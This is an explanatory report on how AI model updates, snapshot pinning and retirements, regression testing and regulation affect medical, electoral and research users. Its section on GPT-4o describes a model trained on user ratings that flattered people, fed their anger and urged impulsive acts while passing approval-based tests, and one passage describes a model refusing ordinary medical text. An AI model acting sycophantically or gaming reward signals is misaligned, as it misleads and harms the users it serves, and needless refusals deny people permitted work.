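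Bansal and colleagues also suggest that developers add a penalty during retraining for each new error on a case that the previous version got right. A heavier penalty makes the new version's mistakes more familiar to its users but sometimes makes it less accurate. In tests on three datasets, including one on hospital deaths, the penalty could often improve compatibility with little loss of accuracy. A device maker could include a minimum compatibility score among the pass marks in its plan, though the FDA does not ask for one in its guidance.

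### Devices built on another company's model

In the alarm and sepsis examples, the maker controls its own model. Many newer products send their requests to a general language model that another company owns and can change. NHS Safe Summarisation, one of the products at MHRA's workshop, uses a language model to summarize patients' notes for clinicians. A faulty update to such a tool could cause the problem of the missing drug allergy.

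Workshop participants thought that a maker could probably handle small edits to the product's prompt within a plan, as long as it documented them and the results stayed within set limits. They saw a move to another version of the underlying model as riskier and, in most cases, outside what a plan could cover. But if a maker builds on a fixed snapshot, the provider will eventually retire it, and the maker must then make a change that it did not choose and that its plan probably doesn't allow.

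A device built on an outside model is also subject to the model owner's policies. The model may affect what the device refuses to answer, how it formats its output and the device maker's control over versions, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). In AI Watchman's tests, GPT-5 refused two pages on abortion, and a summarizer built on a model that refused medical text in this way might fail on an ordinary discharge letter.

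Testing is harder as well, since a language model can summarize the same notes differently each time. Participants suggested measuring the errors that matter for the task, such as invented facts, missing information and misplaced emphasis. Finding rare errors requires checking many summaries. If an update causes one summary in 200 to omit an allergy, a clinician who checks 100 summaries has only a 39% chance of seeing at least one such error (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), and would need to check about 600 for a 95% chance. A second AI model could check the summaries instead, but it may miss the same errors.

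Hospitals often rely on the clinician who reads each AI-written summary to catch its mistakes. Workshop participants doubted that this protection would last, because people check less carefully once they trust a tool. They suggested that developers watch for signs of this, such as clinicians spending less time on each review.

FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on August 18, 2026. The paper is not guidance and does not change any rules. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA recognizes that a device can change when an outside developer updates its underlying model, and asks how the device maker should detect this. The options for controlling changes range from having the maker note them in its own records to requiring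 FDA's permission before each one, with predetermined plans in between.

FDA is also considering letting a model's developer voluntarily submit a file of confidential information about the model. Device makers could then refer to the file in their applications. This could help FDA's reviewers understand what they are authorizing, but the file would be of little use after the model changes unless the developer had to report the changes.

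A more far-reaching suggestion is that FDA could accept more uncertainty when it authorizes a device, in return for closer monitoring afterward. Clinicians might review samples of the device's output, and the maker might repeat its benchmark tests at intervals. The argument is that no test before release can cover everything people might ask a language model. But the first patients to use the device would bear the uncertainty, and monitoring would help them only if somebody detected a fault soon enough and had the power to reverse the update.

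The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. In October, US and UK officials discussed their efforts to develop frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### Chatbots that are not medical devices

None of these controls apply to most of the AI that patients consult. US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. ChatGPT answers medical questions among many others, and OpenAI does not sell it as a diagnostic tool. Even when OpenAI launched a dedicated health section, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI said that over 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week.

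Some software for professionals is also exempt. Among other conditions, it must support a clinician's judgment without replacing it and let the clinician independently review the basis for its advice. Chatbots fit poorly into such categories because the kind of help they give can change during a conversation. Arnold & Porter note that a tool might begin with general information and become more directive as the patient keeps asking questions.

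A developer can therefore change how a chatbot responds to chest pain without telling FDA, and researchers have to find out afterward by repeating the same medical tests on successive models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 medical questions and 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and skin photographs. They counted how often the answers included a medical disclaimer, such as a statement that the AI is not a doctor. The share fell from 26.3% among 2022 models to 0.97% among 2025 models for the questions, and from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025 for the images.

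It is less clear whether this did any harm. Many people skip standard warnings, and a correct answer without one may be more useful than a vague answer with one. But a patient who had learned to take a missing warning as a sign that the chatbot was confident would have been misled more and more often.

OpenAI's own test, *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), shows how much models' answers to health questions have improved. It scores them on 5,000 health conversations, using criteria written by 262 physicians. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, GPT-4o 32%, and o3, released in April 2025, 60%. If a rule had kept patients on GPT-4o for stability, they would have missed this large improvement.

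The researchers also asked physicians to write the best answers they could, starting from answers by OpenAI's models. The physicians improved on the answers of the September 2024 models, but not on those of the newest models seven months later. A doctor used to correcting the chatbot in 2024 may have been wasting time, or making good answers worse, by the following spring. Such rapid change also makes it hard for a hospital to write lasting instructions on when staff should overrule an AI tool.

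Both studies compare models released under different names, so they can't show what happens when a chatbot changes under the same name, which is the kind of change patients are least likely to notice. An average score can also hide many changed answers, as it did with GPT-4's medical exam results in 2023, so anyone who repeats a clinical test should publish both the overall score and the number of answers that switched from right to wrong.

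Hospitals in the United States have had one other source of information, a federal health-IT rule known as HTI-1. Since January 2025, it has required companies that sell certified electronic records to give customers up-to-date descriptions of the predictive tools they supply with them. The descriptions must cover how the developer monitors a tool's performance and how often it releases updates. A hospital can learn from them that its sepsis model is updated every year, for example, but the rule does not require anyone to alert nurses on the day a new version arrives.

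In December 2025, the office responsible for the rule proposed removing these descriptions as part of a wider cut in regulation. Without them, hospitals would rely mostly on their contracts with suppliers to learn about changes to tools that FDA does not regulate. The requirement never covered doctors' use of personal ChatGPT accounts, for example to look up a dose. In such cases, neither the hospital nor the records company would know which model had answered.

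## Does version pinning let users keep a model unchanged?

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can protect itself from some updates by pinning a snapshot. This usually keeps the weights fixed for a year or more, but the provider can still change the filters and software around them. People who use a chatbot through its app can rarely pin a version.

### Snapshots and aliases

Every API request names a model. If a developer's code requests gpt-5-2025-08-07, OpenAI uses that snapshot until the company retires it, but if the code requests the alias gpt-5, OpenAI uses whichever snapshot it has assigned to that alias. The code keeps running when OpenAI reassigns the alias, so the developer may not notice the change. OpenAI reassigned the gpt-4o alias shortly before the 2024 US election, while customers who had pinned the May snapshot kept it.

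Users cannot always tell from a model's name whether it is pinned. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias, but claude-sonnet-4-6 is a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic stopped including dates in model names with that generation. Google Cloud offers aliases that always point to the latest stable version. The alias gemini-2.0-flash pointed to gemini-2.0-flash-001, but Google Cloud lists gemini-2.5-pro as both an alias and the version it points to.

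Abraham and Bucknall checked the public documentation of nine model developers. All nine use names that include a version or date, but only five document a name that customers can pin. Only two publish a list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to. One researcher did the scoring, and the other then checked the evidence.

The model behind an alias can change a lot while the name stays the same. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat had ten documented releases in nineteen months, or about one every two months. With version 2.5, DeepSeek combined its general and programming models but kept both old names, so deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder led to the same model. Old software kept working, and users could follow the changes in the release notes. But a developer who had tested deepseek-coder in the spring was using a different model by the autumn without having changed any code.

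### When a snapshot retires

A pinned snapshot stays the same until its developer retires it, and then it stops working. Each company sets its own terms for these scheduled retirements.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster timeline. Anthropic promises 60 days' notice in *Model deprecations*. Google Cloud announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out. Microsoft says some models on Azure go through a "deprecated" stage before retirement, while others have only a retirement date.

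| Company (date of terms) | Minimum notice | Access to the old model during the notice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (November 2026) | Six months; three for specialized variants and image models; as little as two weeks for previews | Until the shutdown date |
| Anthropic (December 2026) | 60 days | Until the retirement date |
| Google Cloud (May 2026) | No set number of days | Until the retirement date, but closed to new users for the last month |
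| Microsoft Azure (April 2026) | Varies by model | Closed to new customers from the deprecation date, if there is one |

When OpenAI, Anthropic or Google Cloud retires a pinned model, requests for it fail rather than going to the replacement. This is inconvenient, but it makes the change obvious to customers. Some hosts switch customers automatically instead. Abraham and Bucknall report that Groq, which runs other companies' open models, sends requests for old Llama names to newer versions.

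An alias may also stop working when its snapshot is shut down. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would still work after the snapshot behind it shut down. OpenAI lists the same shutdown date for both, December 11, 2026.

Customers cannot count on the notice period staying the same. The late-2024 version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised six months' notice for most models and guaranteed availability for at least a year after launch. Claude Opus 3 got six months' notice in 2025, but Claude Haiku 3 got 60 days in February 2026. The current version still gives each recent model an earliest retirement date about a year after launch, but labels it "tentative".

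OpenAI appears to have departed from its own policy when it announced on October 14, 2026, that the remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. The list gives no safety or compliance reason for the shorter notice. At least one user complained on OpenAI's developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

The recommended replacement can also change while customers are testing it. A reply in the forum thread about gpt-5-mini listed GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5. By mid-November, less than a month before GPT-5's shutdown, OpenAI's list showed GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A customer could still move to GPT-5.5, but would then face another retirement sooner than with GPT-6.1 Sol.

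Customers who have trained their own version of a model lose more. If a hospital has fine-tuned GPT-4o on its discharge letters, its version shuts down with GPT-4o on January 14. The hospital also can't train a replacement on OpenAI's self-service platform from January 6, when OpenAI ends new training there for the last customers who still have access. OpenAI says some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by arranging dedicated computing capacity through its sales team.

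Users who buy a model through a cloud host can keep it after its developer retires it. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's cloud service Bedrock listed Claude 3 Haiku until September 10, 2026, although Anthropic had retired it from its own API on April 20. Bedrock also kept a model from the Canadian developer Cohere for eleven months after Cohere had dropped it. Hosts can also change their retirement dates. In September 2026, Google Cloud moved the retirement of an image model from October 2 to the following March, according to its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

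None of these terms mention elections. Anthropic gave notice on September 30, 2026, that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and retired it on November 30. A voter guide built on that snapshot could therefore keep using it through the midterms on November 3. If the notice had gone out on August 31, the 60 days would have ended on October 30, and the guide's makers would have had to switch models by the last weekend of the campaign.

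### What can change under a pinned name

Anthropic says it does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (which chooses words using the model's probabilities) can change. If a customer notices unexpected differences in a previously stable model, it says such an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

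The same model can also differ between hosts. Together AI publishes the numerical precision it uses for each model, for example a four-bit format for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Groq serves the same weights but doesn't disclose the precision. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts Abraham and Bucknall examined that disclosed it, so customers of the other six might not hear about a change. Another host, Replicate, labels each deployed model with a hash, a code computed from its contents. A researcher who records the hash during a test can later check that Replicate is serving an identical copy. No other company in the study offers this.

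Claude's problems in August and September 2025 show how much can go wrong while the weights stay the same. Anthropic traced users' complaints to three overlapping bugs, described in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025):

- A routing error related to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, degraded some answers from Claude Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests.
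- A faulty setting on servers with Google's TPU chips corrupted some output. This affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- A bug in the compiler, the program that translates a model's code into instructions for the chip, disrupted the step that shortlists the most probable next tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) lists the first fault as lasting from August 5 to September 4 and affecting the API, so pinning a version did not protect users from it. A company that tested its product on August 4 and kept the same snapshot could have been sending its customers worse answers the next day.

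Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, and a request for one snapshot may go to any of them. The company aims for equivalent results, but each kind of chip needs its own software, and the bugs produced different symptoms on different chips. Anthropic said the reports were confusing because they did not point to a single cause. It also said it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. The explanation is plausible, but customers could not check it.

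The faults of March and April 2026 were different because they did not affect the API. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that two of the three changes altered how its programming tool used the model. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works on a problem, and reversed this on April 7 after complaints. On March 26, it made a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. The change instead cleared it at every turn, which made Claude forgetful until Anthropic fixed the fault on April 10. The third change was the instruction to write shorter answers.

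A company that called the API directly and wrote its own system prompt avoided these faults. But they reached the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit that developers use to build products. A developer who pinned Sonnet 4.6 could still have received a forgetful assistant through the toolkit. To keep a product stable, developers therefore have to pin their toolkits and settings as well as the model.

Providers may also remove settings that users rely on. In the API version dated October 21, 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting and two related controls over randomness. Under earlier API versions, its newer models already rejected any value other than the default for these settings. Researchers who relied on a low temperature to get more consistent answers now have to ask each question more times.

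Users control everything only if they download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and keep the software unchanged too. No provider can then change or retire the model. A hospital that does this has to find and fix the model's faults itself.

### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT twice

Most people use chatbots through an app, where companies rarely let them choose a snapshot. Paid ChatGPT users could often pick a model by name, but a name such as GPT-4o covered a series of versions, including the overly flattering one that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. No company in Abraham and Bucknall's study discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses.

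On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT the same day. Existing chats reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. API customers kept access to the old models.

Many users objected. Some had relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play or emotional conversations and found GPT-5 too different. Within a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By August 12, it was available to all paid users, and Altman wrote that if OpenAI ever retired it, "we will give plenty of notice".

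OpenAI announced on January 29, 2026, that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and did so fifteen days later, on February 13. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models had more of the warmth users had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could mean about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because it also counts free users, who could not.

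Business, enterprise and education customers could keep GPT-4o in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT with added instructions) until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI then moved those GPTs to newer models automatically. The last dated GPT-4o snapshots in the API will shut down in January 2027, eleven months after most ChatGPT users lost the model.

GPT-5.1 also stays available longer through the API than in the app. Its API snapshot dates from November 13, 2025, and can be used until April 1, 2027, more than sixteen months later. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, after about four months. A doctor who had got used to it in the app had far less time to adapt than a software company using it through the API.

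### Arguments for and against pinning

Researchers perhaps have the clearest case for pinning. Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions of GPT-4 because OpenAI offered both at once. When developers retire old snapshots, studies of them can't be repeated. The election study by Cen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers shifted on September 3, 2024, a change that remains unexplained. Anthropic retired that snapshot from its API on October 28, 2025, so researchers can no longer look for a cause by asking it the same questions through the API. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access for ongoing and comparative studies when it retires a model. It has promised to preserve its models' weights long term and says it hopes to make past models available again at some point.

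Medical products need pinning because switching to a new underlying model would probably fall outside a device's change control plan. A device maker with 60 days' notice would have to test the replacement, correct any problems and perhaps get a new authorization before the old model became unavailable. Six months is more realistic, but the recent GPT-4o notice suggests that a maker should not count on getting that much notice without a contract.

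Other businesses mainly need time to find out how a new model affects their product, since even a better model can break something. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2025), said it was "impossible to prevent regression on 100% use cases/prompts", especially where developers had tuned their prompts to an older model's quirks. Sanders also said OpenAI generally did not want to force developers to swap models every few months.

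One argument against pinning is that it preserves a model's faults as well as its strengths. OpenAI said that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. One critic quoted by VentureBeat argued that users' campaign to save the model was evidence of its danger, because it had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. The campaign alone doesn't show this, since people also campaign to keep products that are good for them. But the concern is serious, because the users most attached to GPT-4o may have included those it served worst, and a right to keep the model would have left them exposed to its faults.

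Keeping old models available also costs money. A model's weights take up memory on expensive chips even when few people use it, so ten rarely used snapshots need far more hardware than one busy model with the same total traffic. Altman said GPT-4.5 was limited to the most expensive individual plan in August 2025 because "it costs a lot of GPUs". Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. In early December 2026, its list had 16 active models and two awaiting retirement, so the company can maintain many versions at once, though not an unlimited number.

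Cost is a weaker objection to a short extension, because keeping one widely used snapshot until a month after an election, or until a medical device maker finishes its tests, costs much less than keeping every version indefinitely. Customers who need a snapshot for longer could pay to keep it, as OpenAI already allows in some cases through dedicated capacity.

### Fixed weights with logged safety fixes

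A developer might avoid delaying safety fixes for pinned customers by keeping the weights fixed but still changing the safety classifiers. It could record each change in a public log. Under its terms, Anthropic already keeps the weights fixed and can change the classifiers, but it doesn't promise customers a dated record of each change.

Adding a classifier to block certain answers would work well for a narrow fault. Suppose a hospital's pinned model sometimes gives a dangerous dose for a children's medicine. Within hours, the developer could add a classifier that blocks those answers for every customer. The hospital's other results would stay the same, and the log would show why some answers had disappeared.

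A filter would not have fixed GPT-4o's flattery, which ran through many ordinary replies that a filter may not flag individually. Correcting flattery takes further training, which changes the weights and so produces a new snapshot, or at least a new system prompt, which could change the answers just as widely. For such faults, the developer would still need to be able to retire a snapshot early, as OpenAI's safety exception allows.

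A safety fix can also cause harm, for example if a stricter medical filter blocks a hospital's discharge letter. A log would help the hospital find the cause, but only after the letter had been blocked. Unless a fix is urgent, the developer should announce it in advance and let customers test it while the old version is still running.

The log would need limits to be readable, since the configuration codes that Ristea and Mavroudis collected suggest constant minor changes. Customers need to know about every change to a classifier, a hidden instruction or the numerical precision, but not about every replaced machine. Yet the faults of 2025 began in routine infrastructure, where nobody expected the answers to change. The developer should keep a complete internal record of infrastructure changes, so that when a customer reports worse answers, engineers can check what changed that day.

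Developers could also be tempted to describe a switch to a cheaper filter or lower precision as a safety fix. To prevent this, the terms could define precision as part of the pinned model and require developers to state in each log entry the danger the fix addresses. A hospital could then challenge an entry with no stated danger, and would have grounds to ask for the old configuration back.

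## Can regression tests catch the changes that matter to society?

Pinning a snapshot only postpones an update, and people who use a chatbot through its app usually can't pin one. Someone therefore has to find out what a new version gets wrong before the public relies on it. The standard tool is a regression test, which compares the old and new versions' answers to the same questions to find any that have become worse. Developers and their customers can both run one, but it can reveal faults only in the behavior its questions cover. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o did well in OpenAI's tests because none of them measured its main fault.

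### Why a single failed case means little

A programmer can test a tax calculator by storing the correct result for each case. If a result changes after an update, the update has a bug. A chatbot is harder to test because it can word a correct answer in many ways. "Yes, if you request your ballot by October 23" and "You can, but apply by the 23rd" are both right, so a person or another AI model has to grade each answer, and graders make mistakes. For example, an apparent fall in GPT-5.5's score on a test for hateful content came from requests to translate offensive text, which OpenAI's policies allow.

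Updates also change individual answers far more often than they do in ordinary software. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) had five OpenAI models label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and treated each of the ten possible pairs of models as an update. Overall, 10.9% of labels went from right to wrong. Even updates that improved accuracy almost always made at least one correct label wrong. A rule that rejected an update after a single failure would therefore reject nearly all of them.

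Chance explains only some of these new errors. Nearly two-thirds involved comments to which the model gave the same label in all 20 repeats.

A single average score has the opposite problem, because it can hide failures on particular kinds of cases. Only 41 of the 1,000 comments in one dataset were toxic, so a program that called every comment non-toxic would have scored 95.9%, better than any of the models. In the other dataset, of discussions among programmers, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the total but accounted for 90% of the new errors. Ma and colleagues recommend testing "slices", or groups of similar cases, and failing an update if any slice gets worse by more than a set amount.

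The same update can also help one customer and hurt another. Between OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5, accuracy on the 1,000 comments fell from 76.7% to 67.1% with a plain instruction, but rose from 73.3% to 77.4% when the same instruction included two worked examples. A provider's own test results may therefore be of little use in predicting how an update will affect a customer's product.

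### A thousand questions about voting

Suppose a nonprofit keeps 1,000 fixed questions about voting, each with an agreed answer. The old version of a chatbot gets 950 of them right. The table compares two possible updates.

| | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 920 | 920 |
| Newly wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Newly right | 10 | 30 |
| Wrong before and after | 40 | 20 |
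| Accuracy after the update | 93% | 95% |
| McNemar's statistic | 10 | 0 |

After the first update, accuracy falls from 95% to 93%. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the fall. It ignores the 960 questions on which both versions did equally well and looks only at the 40 that changed. If the update made the chatbot neither better nor worse overall, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The statistic is

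(newly wrong − newly right)² ÷ (newly wrong + newly right) = (30 − 10)² ÷ 40 = 10

Chance produces a value this large only about twice in a thousand (p ≈ 0.002), so the chatbot has very probably become worse. A tester who compared the two percentages as if they came from different sets of questions would get a p-value of about 0.06 and, at the usual cutoff of 0.05, would let the update through. This is a good reason to keep the questions fixed. OpenAI uses an exact version of McNemar's test to compare ChatGPT's models, according to its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026).

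The second update leaves accuracy at 95%, and McNemar's statistic is zero, but 30 questions that the model used to answer correctly now get answers that mislead voters. The test misses this because it only compares the number of new errors with the number of corrections, so somebody has to read the 30 answers.

The errors may also be concentrated in one place. Suppose the set has 20 questions about each state, and 12 of the 30 new errors concern Arizona. If the old version got 19 of the Arizona questions right and the new one still misses the other, the state's accuracy drops from 95% to 35% while the national figure stays the same. Testing each state separately would reveal this. At a cutoff of 0.05, fifty tests could also produce two or three false alarms after a harmless update, but the tester could use a cutoff of 0.001 instead and still flag Arizona's drop, which has a p-value of about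 0.0005.

Some of the 30 errors may be due to chance. A chatbot that answers a question correctly nine times out of ten has a 9% chance of being right on the first run and wrong on the second, even with no update in between. A hundred such questions would produce about nine false "new errors". To identify these, the nonprofit could ask each of the 60 changed questions 20 more times on each version, which would take only 2,400 requests.

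### Tests that customers run themselves

A wrong voting deadline is more likely to keep someone from voting than a misspelled county office. In April 2026, Chishti and colleagues proposed a scheme that lets a company building on someone else's model account for such differences when it tests a new version. The company first writes a "production contract", a set of rules with measurable thresholds. It then groups its test questions by the kind of harm a failure would cause and scores each group separately. A "compatibility gate" compares the scores with the contract and blocks the new version if any group falls short. The company can then revise its prompt or switch to a fallback, and test again.

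Chishti and colleagues give the example of a programming assistant. More than 95% of its database code must pass the tests, all of its structured data must be in the right format, and none of its code may break the security rules. The makers of a voter guide might similarly require 95% accuracy overall and no wrong deadlines. The second update in the table would meet the accuracy requirement but fail the deadline requirement if one of its 30 new errors concerned a deadline.

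So far there is little evidence of how well the scheme works. Chishti and colleagues tried it by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. Login and database code mostly held up, but structured data did not. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Knowing this would help a customer before switching models. But the researchers report no pass rates and no case in which a gate stopped an update. They acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition. Five runs are also too few to test a strict threshold, because a prompt that fails one time in five will pass all five runs about 33% of the time.

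To use the tests as a gate, a company must also be able to refuse an update, which it can do only while its pinned snapshot is available. A company that uses an alias can run the same tests, but only after its customers have started getting the new answers.

### How a flattering GPT-4o passed OpenAI's tests

In the spring of 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25. Its release notes mentioned better problem-solving in science and mathematics, better choices about what to remember, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded.

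The new version turned out to be sycophantic, or overly agreeable. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward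 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People's ratings can favor answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness, and the results mostly looked good. Its safety tests focused on malicious users, with some coverage of subjects such as suicide and health. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

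Staff who specialize in the model's behavior also talked to it. Some thought it "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none named sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its launch tests measured sycophancy.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed because it partly counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had just been trained to get better ratings. A model that flatters users would likely do well on such a test.

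OpenAI chose to trust good metrics over the vague unease of some of its testers, and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. In its first public account, that week, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It did not disclose that testers had had doubts before the launch until its second account, on May 2.

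In the second account, OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a new version before release.
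- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

### What OpenAI's later releases show

OpenAI made another quick rollback in June 2025, when it withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring after release, rather than a launch test, had detected more content flags.

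The evidence that the tests themselves have improved is stronger. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 mental health experts contributed, and answers that fell short of the company's standards became 65–80% less common, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*. The company used new tests of emotional reliance and mental health to compare the updated model with the August 15 version. It said it would add both subjects to its standard tests, and both appear in its 2026 results.

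Those results include another conflict between a test and a trial with users. For its mental health tests, OpenAI has a program play a difficult user in long conversations and measures the share of the model's replies that comply with company policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the report on its August update, gives these scores for successive ChatGPT models:

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
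|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.6% | 98.1% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 96.5% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 83.9% | 85.2% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

Between June and August, the share of replies about self-harm that broke the policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI found the increase statistically significant but released the update anyway, because a trial with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two results differed.

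This resembles the April 2025 decision, when trial results also outweighed a warning, but this trial looked for harmful responses, which is much better than counting approval. Delay would also have kept people on a model that made more factual errors. The test conversations are deliberately hard, so the 9.9% doesn't describe ordinary use.

The decision was defensible, but a trial can easily miss a rise in rare failures. If the rate of harmful replies doubled from one to two in 10,000 conversations, OpenAI would need about 235,000 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. OpenAI did not give the trial's size when it explained the decision.

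The result also depends on the baseline. The August model was safer on self-harm than the May version and looks worse only when compared with the June version. A developer that could choose the baseline after seeing the results could present the same update as progress or as a setback.

The August report has no section on sycophancy, so readers can't tell from it whether OpenAI ran the test it had promised to add. OpenAI has also been inconsistent in keeping its promise to explain known limitations. It did so in June 2025, when it warned that a new voice mode might sometimes vary in pitch or produce sounds resembling advertisements. Its note on the May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant described improvements in style and quality and announced the removal of canvas, a writing and coding feature, but gave no known limitations. The table's scores for that update came out ten weeks after its release.

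A very simple test can catch some faults. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking worked on a question at two of its settings. It also mistakenly reduced the time for a third setting, "Extended", which people choose for more careful answers. OpenAI restored that setting on February 4, 25 days later. Comparing the settings before and after the change would have exposed the mistake at once.

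### Who writes the political questions?

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias, and each wrote its own questions. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, which came from US party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five versions, from an emotionally charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. GPT-5 Thinking grades the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. It looks for five faults:

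1. dismissing the user's view;
2. amplifying the user's slant;
3. stating political opinions as the model's own;
4. covering only one side;
5. refusing to answer without a good reason.

OpenAI found that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than earlier models, which scored up to 0.138. Charged liberal questions caused more bias than charged conservative ones.

Anthropic tests for political bias with pairs of requests that take opposite sides, such as one for an essay defending Democrats' health policy and one for an essay defending Republicans'. A model does badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

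Both tests could miss a serious change on one subject. Anthropic's test averages nine pairs per topic. If an update made Claude completely one-sided on abortion and changed nothing else, its score would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points, less than the gap between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. That change would matter more than any other in the days before a referendum on abortion. Developers should therefore publish the results for each topic as well as the average.

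Both companies also train their models toward what they measure. OpenAI says it built its evaluation to "test and train" its models. During training, Anthropic rewards Claude for traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as liberal or conservative. This isn't dishonest, but a model can improve more on familiar kinds of question than on new ones. Anthropic has published its questions, so outsiders can repeat the test, but any developer can also train on them.

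Keeping some test questions out of training would help. OpenAI already does something similar for security. Half of the hostile prompts in one set of tests for GPT-6 Astra came from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). An outside group could write the political questions and change some of them before each election.

The graders are models too. Anthropic graded with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that GPT-5 agreed with Claude's grades on 92% of the cases GPT-5 checked, whereas human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But graders that agree can still be wrong, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

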